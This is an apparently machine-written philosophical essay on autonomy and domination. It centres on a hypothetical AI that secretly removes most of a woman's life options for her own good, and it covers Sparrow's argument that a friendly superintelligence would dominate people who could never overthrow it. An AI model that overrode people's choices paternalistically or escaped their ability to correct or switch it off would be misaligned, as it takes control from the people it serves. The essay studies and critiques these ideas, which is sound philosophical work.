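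In a 1989 article on Raz, Waldron objects to governments using taxes and subsidies to steer people away from worthless activities. Raz accepts such measures as gentler than punishment, but Waldron thinks they manipulate people. Someone who gives up gambling because a tax has made it too expensive has responded to the tax rather than judged gambling on its merits. The objection seems to apply to removing an option as well, since Mara can't judge the merits of a life she never gets to consider. A defender of Raz could answer that most people have never considered becoming pirates either, and seem to have lost nothing by it. That answer works for piracy, whose faults are obvious, but less well for a life whose faults Mara would have to think about.

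Raz's own condition of independence sets another limit. Although he sees little value in bad options, he opposes using coercion to stop people from doing wrong when they harm nobody. He argues that criminal penalties are indiscriminate, because a prisoner loses nearly all his good options along with the bad one, and that coercion violates a person's independence and shows a lack of respect. An AI that could remove only the bad option would face only the second objection, and the force of that objection would depend on how the AI removed the option.

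### The God Machine

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu imagine the God Machine, a device that removes only very bad options. It is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide on a gravely immoral act such as murder, torture or rape, or has just decided on one, the machine makes them change their mind or forget about it. It doesn't stop petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether people's dislike of the idea has a rational basis.

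In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris objects to making wrongdoing impossible. He quotes Milton's God, who says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris places freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Without the freedom to fall, he argues, doing good is not a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". In his view, society should make bad acts wrong and give people moral, legal and prudential reasons to avoid them, but it shouldn't make them impossible.

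Persson and Savulescu reply with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you do the right thing after weighing the reasons, but a mechanism in your brain would have forced you to do it if you had been about to decide otherwise. Since the mechanism never had to act, you reasoned exactly as you would have without it, so you seem to deserve just as much praise.

This seems right about people whom the machine never touches, and most people never come close to committing murder. It doesn't help the person whose mind the machine changes, who deserves no credit for sparing the victim. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* includes a doubt about whether the story makes sense, given how intentions relate to beliefs and desires. If a man still hates his neighbour and believes that killing him would be easy and safe, it is hard to see how his intention alone could vanish.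 The machine might have to change his beliefs or his hatred too, a much larger intrusion than its inventors describe.

Milton's line also supports Harris's argument less than it seems to. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris about drugs and other direct ways of changing people's emotions, distinguishes two readings. If the line means that people already behave well enough, it is plainly false. If it means that they are capable of behaving well, it is compatible with wanting to help them do so more often.

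The remaining dispute is whether people lose anything when they lose an option they never try to take. Harris compares the machine to a locked room whose occupant doesn't know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu answer that if the occupant wants to stay and believes he could leave, he stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his decision. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris cites John Locke's original version of the example, in which the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go.

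Harris adds three cases in which he finds it absurd to say that nobody has lost anything. Someone secretly cancels your passport, and you never find out because you never travel. Seriously ill people save up painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the machine replaces the pills with sugar. The machine wipes out your ability to speak Italian while you sleep, and you die without having had occasion to use it.

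The two sides are partly answering different questions. Persson and Savulescu are mainly concerned with whether a person acts freely and deserves credit, and Harris with whether she has lost a liberty, so both can be right about the locked room. But Harris's examples are persuasive because travel, Italian and control over one's own death are all worth having. People are proud of a passport and reassured by it even when they stay at home, whereas hardly anyone draws comfort from being able to commit murder. So the examples are weak evidence against a machine that blocks only murder, torture and rape, and much better evidence against Mara's AI, which has removed lives she might have been glad to know were open to her.

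Harris doubts that the machine would keep to its short list. He thinks a machine able to make such fine distinctions would have to think for itself, and might then persuade itself that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation. If it arranged for all future children to be born without them, those children wouldn't know what they were missing. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine's list. But they want some entries to be irrevocable, such as the ban on killing innocent people who don't consent, and would have the machine interfere with assembly members who were about to change those entries.

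They compare the machine's restrictions to the laws of a decent state, which limit freedom without making anyone a slave. They admit that the machine goes further, because people can break laws, but they think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this. That seems right for the acts they list. But people can also disobey a bad law to draw attention to it. If the machine classified an act wrongly, nobody could commit it in protest.

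Raz's conditions apply differently to the two machines. The God Machine removes very few options, none of them worth having, so the range stays adequate, and Raz's claim about the good implies that no valuable autonomy is lost. But it manipulates people by secretly changing their minds in ways that bypass their judgement, and so violates the independence of anyone whose mind it changes. As far as we know, Mara's AI has not interfered with her mind. If it is at fault, that is because it removed 97% of the ways of life open to her, and Raz's defence of removing bad options may not cover most of them.

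### Harmful, immoral and second-best options

The 388 lives could have been objectionable in several ways. Some may have involved serious harm to other people, such as a life in which Mara became a slave trader. The case for removing that option doesn't depend on any view about the value of autonomy, because the victims have a claim not to be enslaved even if the trade would be good for her. Persson and Savulescu also justify their machine by the harm it prevents. Few of the 388 lives are likely to have involved such harm.

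Other options may have been wrong in less drastic ways, like Gauguin's departure, or wrong only according to some people. To remove these, a menu-setter needs a moral view that others may dispute. Sparrow makes this complaint in *Better Living Through Chemistry* about drugs meant to make people more moral, since calling them that presupposes a contested account of acting morally. Even if the AI were right about ethics, Mara could not tell its correct judgements from confident errors. Raz's claim gives the AI some support for removing these options if it can do so without coercion or manipulation. Waldron's point about important areas of life counts against removing them, and so does the chance that one of them is vital to Mara.

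Most of the 388 were probably neither harmful nor immoral. There is nothing wrong with crewing a ship or keeping a lighthouse. If the AI removed them, it must have thought them slightly worse for Mara than the lives it kept, and Raz's argument doesn't support removing them for that reason. As Wall points out, the claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good doesn't imply that it has value only in pursuit of the *best*. Someone who chooses a good life over a slightly better one is still pursuing something good. Raz also thinks that an autonomous person needs a choice between goods, so by removing good lives the AI reduces the range that the second condition requires, even if it stops before the range becomes inadequate.

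There may not even be a fact about which lives are second-best. Wall follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in assuming that good things often can't be ranked in a single correct order. A life at sea offers courage and discovery, a life at the school offers patience and long friendships, and it may be that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Nozick thought that people express their individuality when they choose among goods that can't be ranked, because nothing else has settled how to combine them. If he is right, an AI that judged people's good perfectly would know that many of the lives it removed were no worse than the 12 it kept. It could still have had other reasons to remove them, such as the resources needed to keep them open, but it couldn't justify its choice by claiming to know what was best for her.

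## Limits set by nature, by general rules and by design

Mara could lose 388 ways of life without anyone deciding which ones she should lose. Suppose she always has the same 12 lives to choose from, including the school but not the ship, and only the cause changes. She might live in a mountain valley, far from any coast. A careless worker might burn down the harbour. A law that applies to everybody might ban the kind of ship she could have crewed. Or the AI might remove the ship with Mara in mind. A measure of freedom based only on the available options would give the same result in all four cases.

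### Range and steering

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argues that a person's freedom does not depend on the range of her options. He defines freedom as not being subject to coercion by someone else's arbitrary will. A rock climber who can see only one way off a difficult pitch has hardly any choice, but he is free. If he falls into a crevasse and can't get out, we could call him unfree only figuratively. A courtier who lives in luxury but at the beck and call of a prince may be less free than a poor peasant.

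Hayek holds that a coerced person still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that the one he wants is the least painful. Coercion requires both a threat of harm and an intention to bring about certain conduct. Someone who borrows the library book I wanted changes my plans without coercing me. Hayek concludes that an act which isn't aimed at making a person do anything affects her freedom no more than a fire or a flood would, even if it leaves her with few alternatives, all distressing. On this view, Mara has lost no freedom in the valley or after the fire.

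The AI's version is harder to judge, because the AI intended to affect how Mara lives but hasn't obviously threatened her. Hayek says that withholding a benefit isn't normally coercion. A famous painter doesn't coerce a customer by refusing to paint a portrait for less than a huge fee. But the owner of the only working spring in an oasis can coerce the people who settled there, because they can't live without water. The AI is like the painter if Mara can turn down all 12 lives and still manage tolerably, but like the owner of the spring if it controls every job and house.

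Hayek says that a coerced person acts for someone else's purpose, and he also objects that the only overall design her actions then fit into is another mind's. The second objection can apply even if the AI wants what is good for Mara. How far it applies depends on how the AI chose the 12 options. Much of the design is still hers if the AI would be happy with any of them, but almost none of it is if the AI built the menu so that she would take the school.

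### Which obstacles make a person less free

Philosophers disagree about which obstacles reduce freedom. On the broadest view, all of them do, including mountains and gravity. Hayek thinks this view confuses freedom with power and lets governments take control of people's lives in the name of making them freer. Some theorists of negative liberty count every obstacle that other people create, on purpose or not. Others count only intended obstacles, and still others count those for which someone is morally responsible. In a 1983 article, the political theorist David Miller discusses a person shut in a room. If the wind blew the door closed, he is stuck but not unfree. If somebody locked it without checking, or a caretaker forgot to do his rounds, he is unfree even though nobody meant to confine him.

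The table shows whether losing the ship makes Mara less free under each answer. For intended obstacles, it uses Hayek's version, in which someone must be trying to steer her.

| How she lost the ship | All obstacles count | Obstacles people create | Obstacles meant to steer her | Obstacles someone is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | Yes | No | No | No |
| Careless fire | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
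| General ban | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| AI's selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual answer to Berlin's worry is to keep wants out of the definition of freedom. Dowding and van Hees (2007) argue that this produces strange results of its own. These results might disappear if the definition included the intentions of whoever imposes the constraint.

Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, rejects their argument and defends responsibility instead. He thinks freedom matters partly because restricting people can be disrespectful. Intentional restrictions show ill will, as Berlin pointed out, but Hindriks argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. A dictator might flood a valley for a reservoir without asking whether anyone lives there. He has no plan for the villagers, so by Hayek's reasoning their loss of freedom is the same as if the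 river had risen by itself. Hindriks seems right that the two cases differ. An AI could easily act like this dictator if, for instance, it turned the harbour into a power station, knowing but not caring that the sailors would lose their ships.

His argument fits Mara's AI less well, because the AI shows neither ill will nor indifference. She would have to say that it respects her welfare but not her judgement, which is close to the insult Scanlon saw in not letting people decide things for themselves.

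Sometimes nobody in particular is responsible for limiting a person's options. *One Oligarch, his Freedom, and Capitalism's Shackles* (Kudryavtseva, 2025) examines the political theorist Lea Ypi's proposal that capitalism limits people's freedom through "structural" constraints. Mara's options could shrink in a similar way if 388 separate AI systems each stopped supporting one way of life for its own reasons. She would lose as much as if one AI had planned it, but she might find nobody to blame.

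### Acting within one's rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks when a choice among limited options is still voluntary. If nature limits the options, he considers the choice voluntary, since a person who would rather fly can still walk voluntarily. If other people limit them, whether the choice is voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

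Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The two most popular marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last man and the last woman can marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but those people were entitled to marry someone else, so Nozick holds that the last two act voluntarily if they marry. He says the same about a worker who must take an unpleasant job or starve, if everyone else acted within their rights.

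G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, objects that whether someone is forced to do something can't depend on other people's rights. He imagines two farms that villagers cross, the first because they have a right of way and the second because the farmer doesn't mind. Each farmer then puts up a fence that nobody can climb. Nozick has to say that only the first farmer forces the villagers to go round, even though the villagers at both farms take the long way for the same reason. Cohen adds that on Nozick's view of freedom, a justly imprisoned murderer hasn't become unfree.

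Cohen's objection is convincing about force. Nozick can still say that the two groups of villagers differ in whether they have a complaint, but that is a claim about justice, and Enoch had already made room for it by asking whether an injustice shaped a preference. Nozick's test would also give the AI an easy way to make Mara's choice voluntary. It could buy the ships, the lighthouses and the orchards at fair prices and decline to let her use them. (Nozick does set a limit, since he thinks nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like.)

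Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, proposes to leave rights out. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. She treats acceptability as an objective matter, so a person can't make an option unacceptable just by disliking it. Her two main examples are about cities:

- Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody would stop her from leaving, and she wants to leave, but she would die on the way. She is free to go, yet she doesn't stay voluntarily.
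- Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence. She isn't free to leave, but the city has everything anyone could ask for and she has no wish to go. She stays voluntarily.

Mara's case resembles Wendy's. Mara has 12 acceptable lives to choose from and teaches because she likes it, so she teaches voluntarily whether mountains or an AI removed the ship as an option. This seems the right answer to Olsaretti's question. But Wendy's example also shows that this answer settles little, because someone still built the fence around her city.

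### Rules for everyone and menus for one

The ban on ships is awkward for Hayek, because legislators deliberately restrict people and threaten those who disobey. He replies that a sufficiently general law doesn't subject anyone to another person's will. A command settles what someone will do, so she can't use her own knowledge to decide, whereas she can use a law as information when making her own plans. A man knows that if he lights a bonfire on his living-room floor, his house will burn down, and that if he sets fire to his neighbour's house, he will go to jail, and he can plan around both facts in the same way. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek adds that lawmakers should intend such rules to last so long that nobody can know which people they will help most.

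By this reasoning, Mara is about as free under the ban as she is in the valley. She can't have the ship, but nobody has decided what she should do instead.

Hayek also contrasts a society that permits everything its general rules don't prohibit with one that prohibits everything it doesn't expressly permit. He thinks liberty doesn't exist where people need permission for most of what they do. If there are exactly 400 ways of life, a list of 388 banned ones has the same effect as a list of 12 approved ones. But people invent new ways to live, and Mara could take up a 401st only under the list of banned ones.

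In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, reaches a similar view about help from a very powerful AI. He begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had taken this for mere respect for the past, until he learned that its purpose is to make the law predictable so that people can plan. He then argues that a much more capable human who helps you can't steer every part of your future and so leaves some of it for you to shape, but a powerful AI might leave you nothing to shape.

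In Yudkowsky's example, an AI wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will make $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250. He appears to have earned 99.975% of the money, but the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI whose policy is to give him a flat $1,000,000 and leave the rest to him.

| What he earns himself | His total if the AI tops him up | His total with the flat gift |
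|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Yudkowsky suggests that the flat gift interferes less than the $250, even though it is 4,000 times as large, because every dollar the man earns makes him a dollar richer. But if the AI had given him the million because it wanted him to end up with exactly $1,999,750, the AI would again have decided the total.

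Yudkowsky notes that this makes the value of help depend on how the AI reached its decision, even when the AI does the same thing. He accepts this because people care about directing their own lives as well as about how their lives turn out. A commenter on his post suggests a simpler version, in which the value of help depends on what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. This version explains the table without requiring anyone to inspect the AI's reasoning.

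A menu made for Mara can work like the top-up. If she had grown up bolder, the AI would have chosen a different 12 to compensate, so her boldness would have made little difference to how safely she lives. Mountains and general bans don't adjust to her in this way. Yudkowsky remarks that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it doesn't adapt to individuals. So he proposes that an AI could help by giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use, and otherwise leaving them alone. He offers this as a minimum that any better proposal would have to match.

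One commenter doubts that such rules could be simple, because rules that improve life in the ways people care about might be so complicated that they would amount to an intelligence making decisions. Someone replied that judges' decisions are complicated too, but people can often predict them because judges think like them. People would find it harder to predict the decisions of an AI that thinks differently.

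Hayek says that laws rather than people rule partly because the lawmaker doesn't know the particular cases to which the law will apply. An AI that can predict everyone does know them, so it could write a ban that names nobody but catches only people like Mara. Hayek's chief safeguard against oppressive general rules is that lawmakers have to live under them, but a ban on sailing is no burden to an AI that has no wish to go to sea. He also suggests that a rule for one group is acceptable if most people both inside and outside the group favour it, which is a better safeguard here, provided that somebody asks them.

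Even so, having to offer everyone the same options limits what an all-knowing menu-setter can do. Suppose again that lives differ only in safety, from 0 to 100, and that refusing every option is much worse than taking any of them. Mara would most like a life at 60, and the AI wants her at 80. Her neighbour Ivo would most like 40, and the AI wants him at 50. With separate menus, the AI can get both results by offering Mara nothing below 80 and Ivo nothing below 50. A single menu can't produce both, because it must include 50 for Ivo, and Mara would prefer 50, which is 10 points from her ideal, to 80, which is 20 points away.

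The AI can still steer both people to some extent. If it wanted Mara at 65, a menu of 50 and 65 would get them both where it wanted them. But each person who shares the menu adds another condition that the menu has to meet. Similarly, the planner in Dasgupta's scheme needed to adjust each person's income separately, because uniform prices weren't enough to steer everyone.

### A challenge that someone has made easier

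Mara may never find out that the AI removed anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a reason why this might not matter. In his lectures *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), he contrasts two views of a good life. On the first, a life is good if it has good effects on the world. On the second, which he prefers, living is a challenge, and a life is good in the way a skilful performance is good, because the person responds well to her circumstances.

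Dworkin calls some circumstances *limitations*, because they restrict how well a person can do, and others *parameters*, because they help define what doing well would be. The fourteen-line rule is a parameter for a poet writing a sonnet, since without such rules there would be no sonnets, while having only ten minutes to write it is a limitation. Mara's century and native language are mostly parameters, because there is no answer to how well she would have met the challenge of living her life as somebody else. Dworkin also counts justice as a parameter. He thinks that living well means living well with a fair share of resources, so if the ship is missing because other people have a just claim to the timber, its absence is part of her challenge.

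He takes a different view of rulers who use education and similar means to protect people from bad lives by keeping those lives out of view. He argues that a challenge does not become more valuable when other people have narrowed and simplified it in advance, whether or not we know they have done it.

Dworkin rejects the reply that wise rulers would make people more likely to have a good life. He says it treats a parameter as a limitation, because it assumes that we can first work out which lives are good and then ask which circumstances would best lead people to them. But if living well means responding well to the right circumstances, we can't know which lives are good until we have settled what circumstances people ought to face. The AI's claim to have improved Mara's chances therefore assumes that we can identify good lives first, which Dworkin denies.

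A chess player whose friend secretly loses on purpose is in a similar position. She hasn't really beaten him, whether or not she finds out. If she had been paired with a weak opponent by chance, she would have won, even if the win wasn't much of an achievement. Living in a valley is like being paired with the weak opponent, while living with the AI's selection may be more like playing the friend.

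Dworkin accepts some interference. He grants that a child whose parents make him practise music may later agree that it made his life better. But the endorsement has to be genuine, and it doesn't count if his parents' methods made him less able to judge the change critically. By this standard, Mara's gratitude is weak evidence if the AI has hidden the alternatives.

*Dworkin on the Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1995) raises two doubts about Dworkin's view. First, Dworkin believes that people have "critical interests", roughly interests in having what is really worth wanting, and it is hard to see how they could be mistaken about these without an independent standard of a good life. Second, taking away an option can leave people with more options. Someone whom others have prevented from becoming a drug addict may have more lives open to her. According to *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Dworkin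 defeats only the less sophisticated kinds of paternalism. He concentrates on people's deepest convictions and neglects how often they hold convictions they have hardly thought about, which the law inevitably helps to shape.

The first doubt is serious, because an AI needs a standard to correctly judge what is good for people. Anyone who accepts that Mara's case is possible has probably rejected part of Dworkin's theory. One can accept his remark about narrowing without the rest of the theory, but it then supports only the claim that meeting an easier challenge is less of an achievement. Mara might reasonably care more about whether her pupils learn to read.

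### Sorting the options and removing them

Like Dworkin's critics, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think that some influence is unavoidable. Their book *Nudge* (2008) describes the director of a school cafeteria who finds that pupils' choices depend on where she puts the food. She could arrange it to make the pupils healthier, to raise profits, or at random, but she has to put it somewhere. Thaler and Sunstein think she might as well help the pupils. They call such an arrangement a nudge if it changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or greatly changing people's incentives, and if people can easily avoid its influence.

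Enoch agrees that no arrangement is neutral. Nature doesn't determine where bacon belongs, or whether employees should have to opt into a pension or out of it. But he denies that this makes all arrangements equal. Every choice has countless causes, including the fact that the person's parents met, and only some of them belong in a good explanation. A decent explanation of why the man who keeps kosher didn't take the bacon has to mention that the cafeteria's owner deliberately put it away from eye level. If the owner had put it there for no particular reason, we probably wouldn't mention its position. So the same arrangement can reduce someone's autonomy more when another person intended its effect. Enoch notes that Raz makes a similar point about coercion.

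This helps to distinguish the AI from the mountains, but what belongs in a good explanation depends on what people take for granted. If everyone came to expect AI-selected menus, people explaining why Mara became a teacher wouldn't mention hers. Oddly, she might then seem more autonomous on Enoch's account just because people had stopped noticing the AI. He suspects that only some contexts should count, but says he isn't sure how to pick them out.

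Thaler and Sunstein's argument also covers much less than Mara's AI has done. If the AI had shown her all 400 lives with its favourite 12 at the top, it would have been nudging her. The list had to have some order, just as a shop has to put its bacon somewhere, and she could still have read on. But the AI didn't have to remove the other 388. When it removed them, it did what Enoch's son did when he took away the dessert.

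Cafeterias have limited shelf space, and no society could keep every way of life open to everyone, so somebody may have to leave some lives out. An AI could defend removing the ship on the ground that ships are expensive. That defence would justify removing the most expensive lives, but it wouldn't justify removing a cheap one on the ground that Mara was likely to choose it.

The difference between sorting options and removing them also shrinks when the list is long. If Mara needs a day to consider each life, the first 12 take less than two weeks and all 400 take more than a year. She will probably never reach the 200th, so the AI could put the ship there and hide it without deleting anything. Enoch holds that the more reliably a nudge works, the more it reduces autonomy, so an order that almost everyone follows is nearly as bad as a shorter list. How well nudges work is disputed, and Enoch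 cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that they work after adjusting for publication bias. The AI could reduce the problem by letting Mara sort the list by whatever matters to her.

The AI could also tell Mara what it is doing. Enoch imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door that explains where the salads and the fries are and why. He thinks customers who go in lose less autonomy than they would without the sign, but still lose a little. Simply giving someone information normally doesn't reduce her autonomy, because it informs her judgement rather than bypassing it. So the AI could leave the ship on the list and tell Mara why it thinks she would be unhappy at sea.

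Enoch thinks some nudges are acceptable. People don't have to deal with everyone on perfectly autonomous terms, and what they owe each other depends on their relationship. In his example, someone raises the question of where to go on holiday only after a good dinner, when his partner is more likely to give way. Doing this once may not matter much, but a relationship in which almost every conversation worked like that would clearly lack something. If the AI decides the order of every list Mara reads, she is in that sort of relationship with it, even if each list is harmless and she could always have scrolled down.

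## Power over the options, and consent to that power

Even if the AI never removes another of the lives Mara can choose from, it could still close the school tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that being subject to such a power makes a person unfree even if it is never used, and he calls this condition domination. People call his view republican because it descends from writers on the Roman republic.

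### Open doors and doorkeepers

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a free man is one who is "not hindered to do what he has a will to". *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) recounts an exchange in which Bishop Bramhall asked Hobbes about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the door is no obstacle to the man until he wants to play.

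Isaiah Berlin objected that if people could free themselves by wanting less, a prisoner could become free just by ceasing to want to leave. He concluded that freedom requires every option to be open, including those a person never tries.

Pettit thinks freedom requires more than Berlin's open doors. There must also be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will. Suppose all of Mara's doors are open, but only because the doorkeeper likes her. If open doors were enough, a person with a hostile doorkeeper could free herself by flattering him until he relented. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave.

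An invented example shows how the three views differ. Mara is choosing between the school, which the AI never blocks, and the ship, which it might block.

| Situation | Chance that the AI stops her | Chance that it would stop her if she chose the ship | The same chance if it turned hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI bars the ship, and she is equally likely to choose either | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI bars the ship, and she wants only the school | 0 | 1 | 1 |
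| The AI would bar the ship only if it turned hostile (a 1% chance), and she is equally likely to choose either | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
| The same, but by charming the AI she has cut the chance of hostility to 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 1 |
| The AI has no power to bar the ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hobbes looks at the first column, which Mara can reduce to zero by changing what she wants. Berlin looks at the second, which she can reduce by being agreeable. Pettit also requires the third to be low, and she can't change it by changing what she wants or being agreeable.

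Flattery isn't quite as absurd as the prisoner's method of learning to like his cell, which leaves him locked in. A prisoner who charms the jailer into opening the door can walk out. That is a real gain, though she has to keep flattering him to preserve it and can't rely on it. A defender of Berlin can admit all this and still ask whether it calls for a new definition of freedom.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes the doorkeeper as having standby control. Roman writers thought that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave, and Pettit compares the slave to a wife whose husband has legal powers she lacks, and to a worker whose employer may fire anyone at will. The husband or employer may even wish he didn't have the power. Someone who can interfere only with difficulty or at some risk dominates less.

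Pettit treats natural obstacles differently. If mountains keep Mara from the sea, she lacks the ability to go, so the question of whether she is free to go doesn't arise. He still wants societies to help people who lack health, money or information, partly because they are easy to dominate.

### Whether non-interference already explains it

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom is the absence of interference, and that this already explains why the slave of a kindly master is unfree. *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) restates their reply.

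Power over a person's options can make her less free by closing off combinations of actions. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to a railway, where one turning leads to a main line with many branches and another to a siding. Suppose that this year Mara can criticise the AI or keep quiet, and next year she can teach or go to sea. That makes four combinations. If the AI would close both careers to a critic, she can still criticise it or teach, but not both. Only two combinations remain, and both require her to keep quiet. A slave who escapes interference by pleasing her master is unfree in the same way, because many of the combinations open to other people are closed to her.

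The other part concerns probability. A kindly master may lose his temper, or someone harsher may take his place. Carter and Kramer weight each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to do the thing it would prevent. Other things being equal, a slave is therefore less free than someone without a master, however mild the master is today.

Republicans reply that a dominated person is unfree even if she is extremely unlikely ever to suffer interference. Liberals such as Carter answer that such a case is highly unrealistic, and that if it did occur, the person's situation would be neither precarious nor frightening, and there would be no reason to call her unfree.

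A master this unlikely to interfere is probably unrealistic among humans, but Mara's case stipulates something very like one. If the AI is about as likely to turn on her as lightning is to strike her, Carter and Kramer have to say that she is almost entirely free to lead any of the 12 lives, while Pettit has to say that she isn't free in choosing any of them. Examples of actual slaves can't settle the disagreement, because no slave ever had such a reliable master.

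The two theories give similar advice when nobody can be sure how the AI will behave. Kramer points out that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to keep anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. So a person who is unsure whether the AI is benevolent has a reason to limit its power, even if they don't accept Pettit's definition.

Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is ever free, because some group might always seize the state and do as it liked. Pettit counts only power that someone can use with impunity, which excludes many everyday dangers, but people who had seized the state would have impunity. The problem is worse for the political theorists Christian List and Laura Valentini, who also require non-interference to be secure but count every constraint, including ones that somebody would have to answer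 for. To show this, Carter and Shnayderman rewrite List and Valentini's passage about a slave and his master so that it describes a man called Mark, whose wife could stab him whenever he naps.

A republican could reply that the AI already has its power, while the conspirators would first have to get theirs. But Mark's wife also already has power over him, because she has a knife, and other people would hold her to account for using it. If that accountability is why Mark isn't her slave, the important question about Mara's AI is whether anyone could hold it to account for what it did to her.

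Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, offers a third explanation of the slave's unfreedom, and denies that there could be a master who doesn't interfere. Prison walls interfere with a prisoner even while he sits still. Similarly, a city's ban on white houses interferes with homeowners even before anyone enforces it. On this view a slave suffers actual interference for as long as she is a slave, so we can explain her unfreedom without estimating how likely her master is to use his power. The argument works well for slavery, and it would presumably also apply to an AI that required everyone to ask its permission before going to sea, even if it always said yes. It works less well for an AI that could make such a rule but hasn't, because then it isn't obvious what is interfering.

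### Friendly superintelligence

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, with luck, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Some people would settle for that, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that Pettit's theory shows what is wrong with it. Sparrow has in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, and a friendly one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in steps:

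1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid domination.
3. If we should want to avoid domination, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. So we shouldn't want one to exist.

The third step depends on the claim that such an AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, meaning that the people affected have no reliable control over the interference. Interference can be arbitrary in this sense without being random or done for bad reasons.

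Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, in reply to the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only for our good. Pettit agrees about human paternalists, who put their own view of a person's interests above hers.

An AI that asks people what they want and acts on the answer might still not meet Sparrow's standard for a government. He thinks a government must listen, give reasons, and lose its power if citizens reject those reasons. The ultimate check is that they can overthrow it, and he doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. An AI that consulted Mara every morning and always did as she asked could still stop doing so.

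Designers might instead try to build an AI that could never act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that they could, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent or genuinely intelligent. He also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which holds that free people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence.

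The point about overthrowing the ruler needs a qualification, because Mara can't overthrow her government either. Citizens can do that only when enough of them act together, so Sparrow's argument works only if all of them together couldn't overthrow the AI. He takes this claim from writers on superintelligence, who expect it to outwit any attempt to limit it. If they are right, consultation can't protect people from domination. But the claim depends on how capable an AI is and what it controls, so the conclusion doesn't automatically extend to an AI that selects people's menus and that their representatives could switch off.

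### The comparison with God

Luck replies that the same argument would make God's existence unwelcome. If we put "God" in place of "a friendly superintelligence", the first two steps don't change, and the third becomes the claim that people who don't want anything to dominate them shouldn't want God to exist. The reply applies to any being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, even one who could intervene in the world but never does.

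Luck then looks for a difference that would let someone accept the argument about AI but reject the one about God. If the AI's friendliness doesn't answer the argument, God's goodness doesn't either. Nor does God's willingness to listen, since nobody could remove God from power. A perfectly good being can't want to do evil, but believers still consider God an agent, and a decent person who couldn't want to torture a child is an agent too. People can't look God in the eye as an equal either. So anyone who would be glad if God existed has to reject one of the argument's steps.

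Luck rejects the claim that we should want to be as free as possible, and argues that we should want to be free except where somebody ought to be able to stop us. Luck imagines that human beings, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that has or might soon have a superintelligence. In one version, their AI can't act against human interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. The second AI dominates them, yet that future is plainly better. Luck calls people's freedom under such a ruler "optimal freedom", meaning as much freedom as they can have while the ruler can still interfere when it would be right to.

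Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children intimacy and adequate care without some power they could abuse. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as good care allows. Luck grants that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and uses the example only to show that domination can be permissible.

Some people hope there is no God, partly because they dislike the idea of a ruler who can't be removed, so comparing a superintelligence to God won't trouble them. The comparison is a stronger challenge to readers who would welcome God and object to a superintelligence only because it would dominate them. They could still oppose building one because, unlike with God, people have to decide whether to create it, and they might not be able to tell a good ruler from a convincing imitation. But that worry is about whether the builders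 would succeed, and Sparrow claims that even success would be bad.

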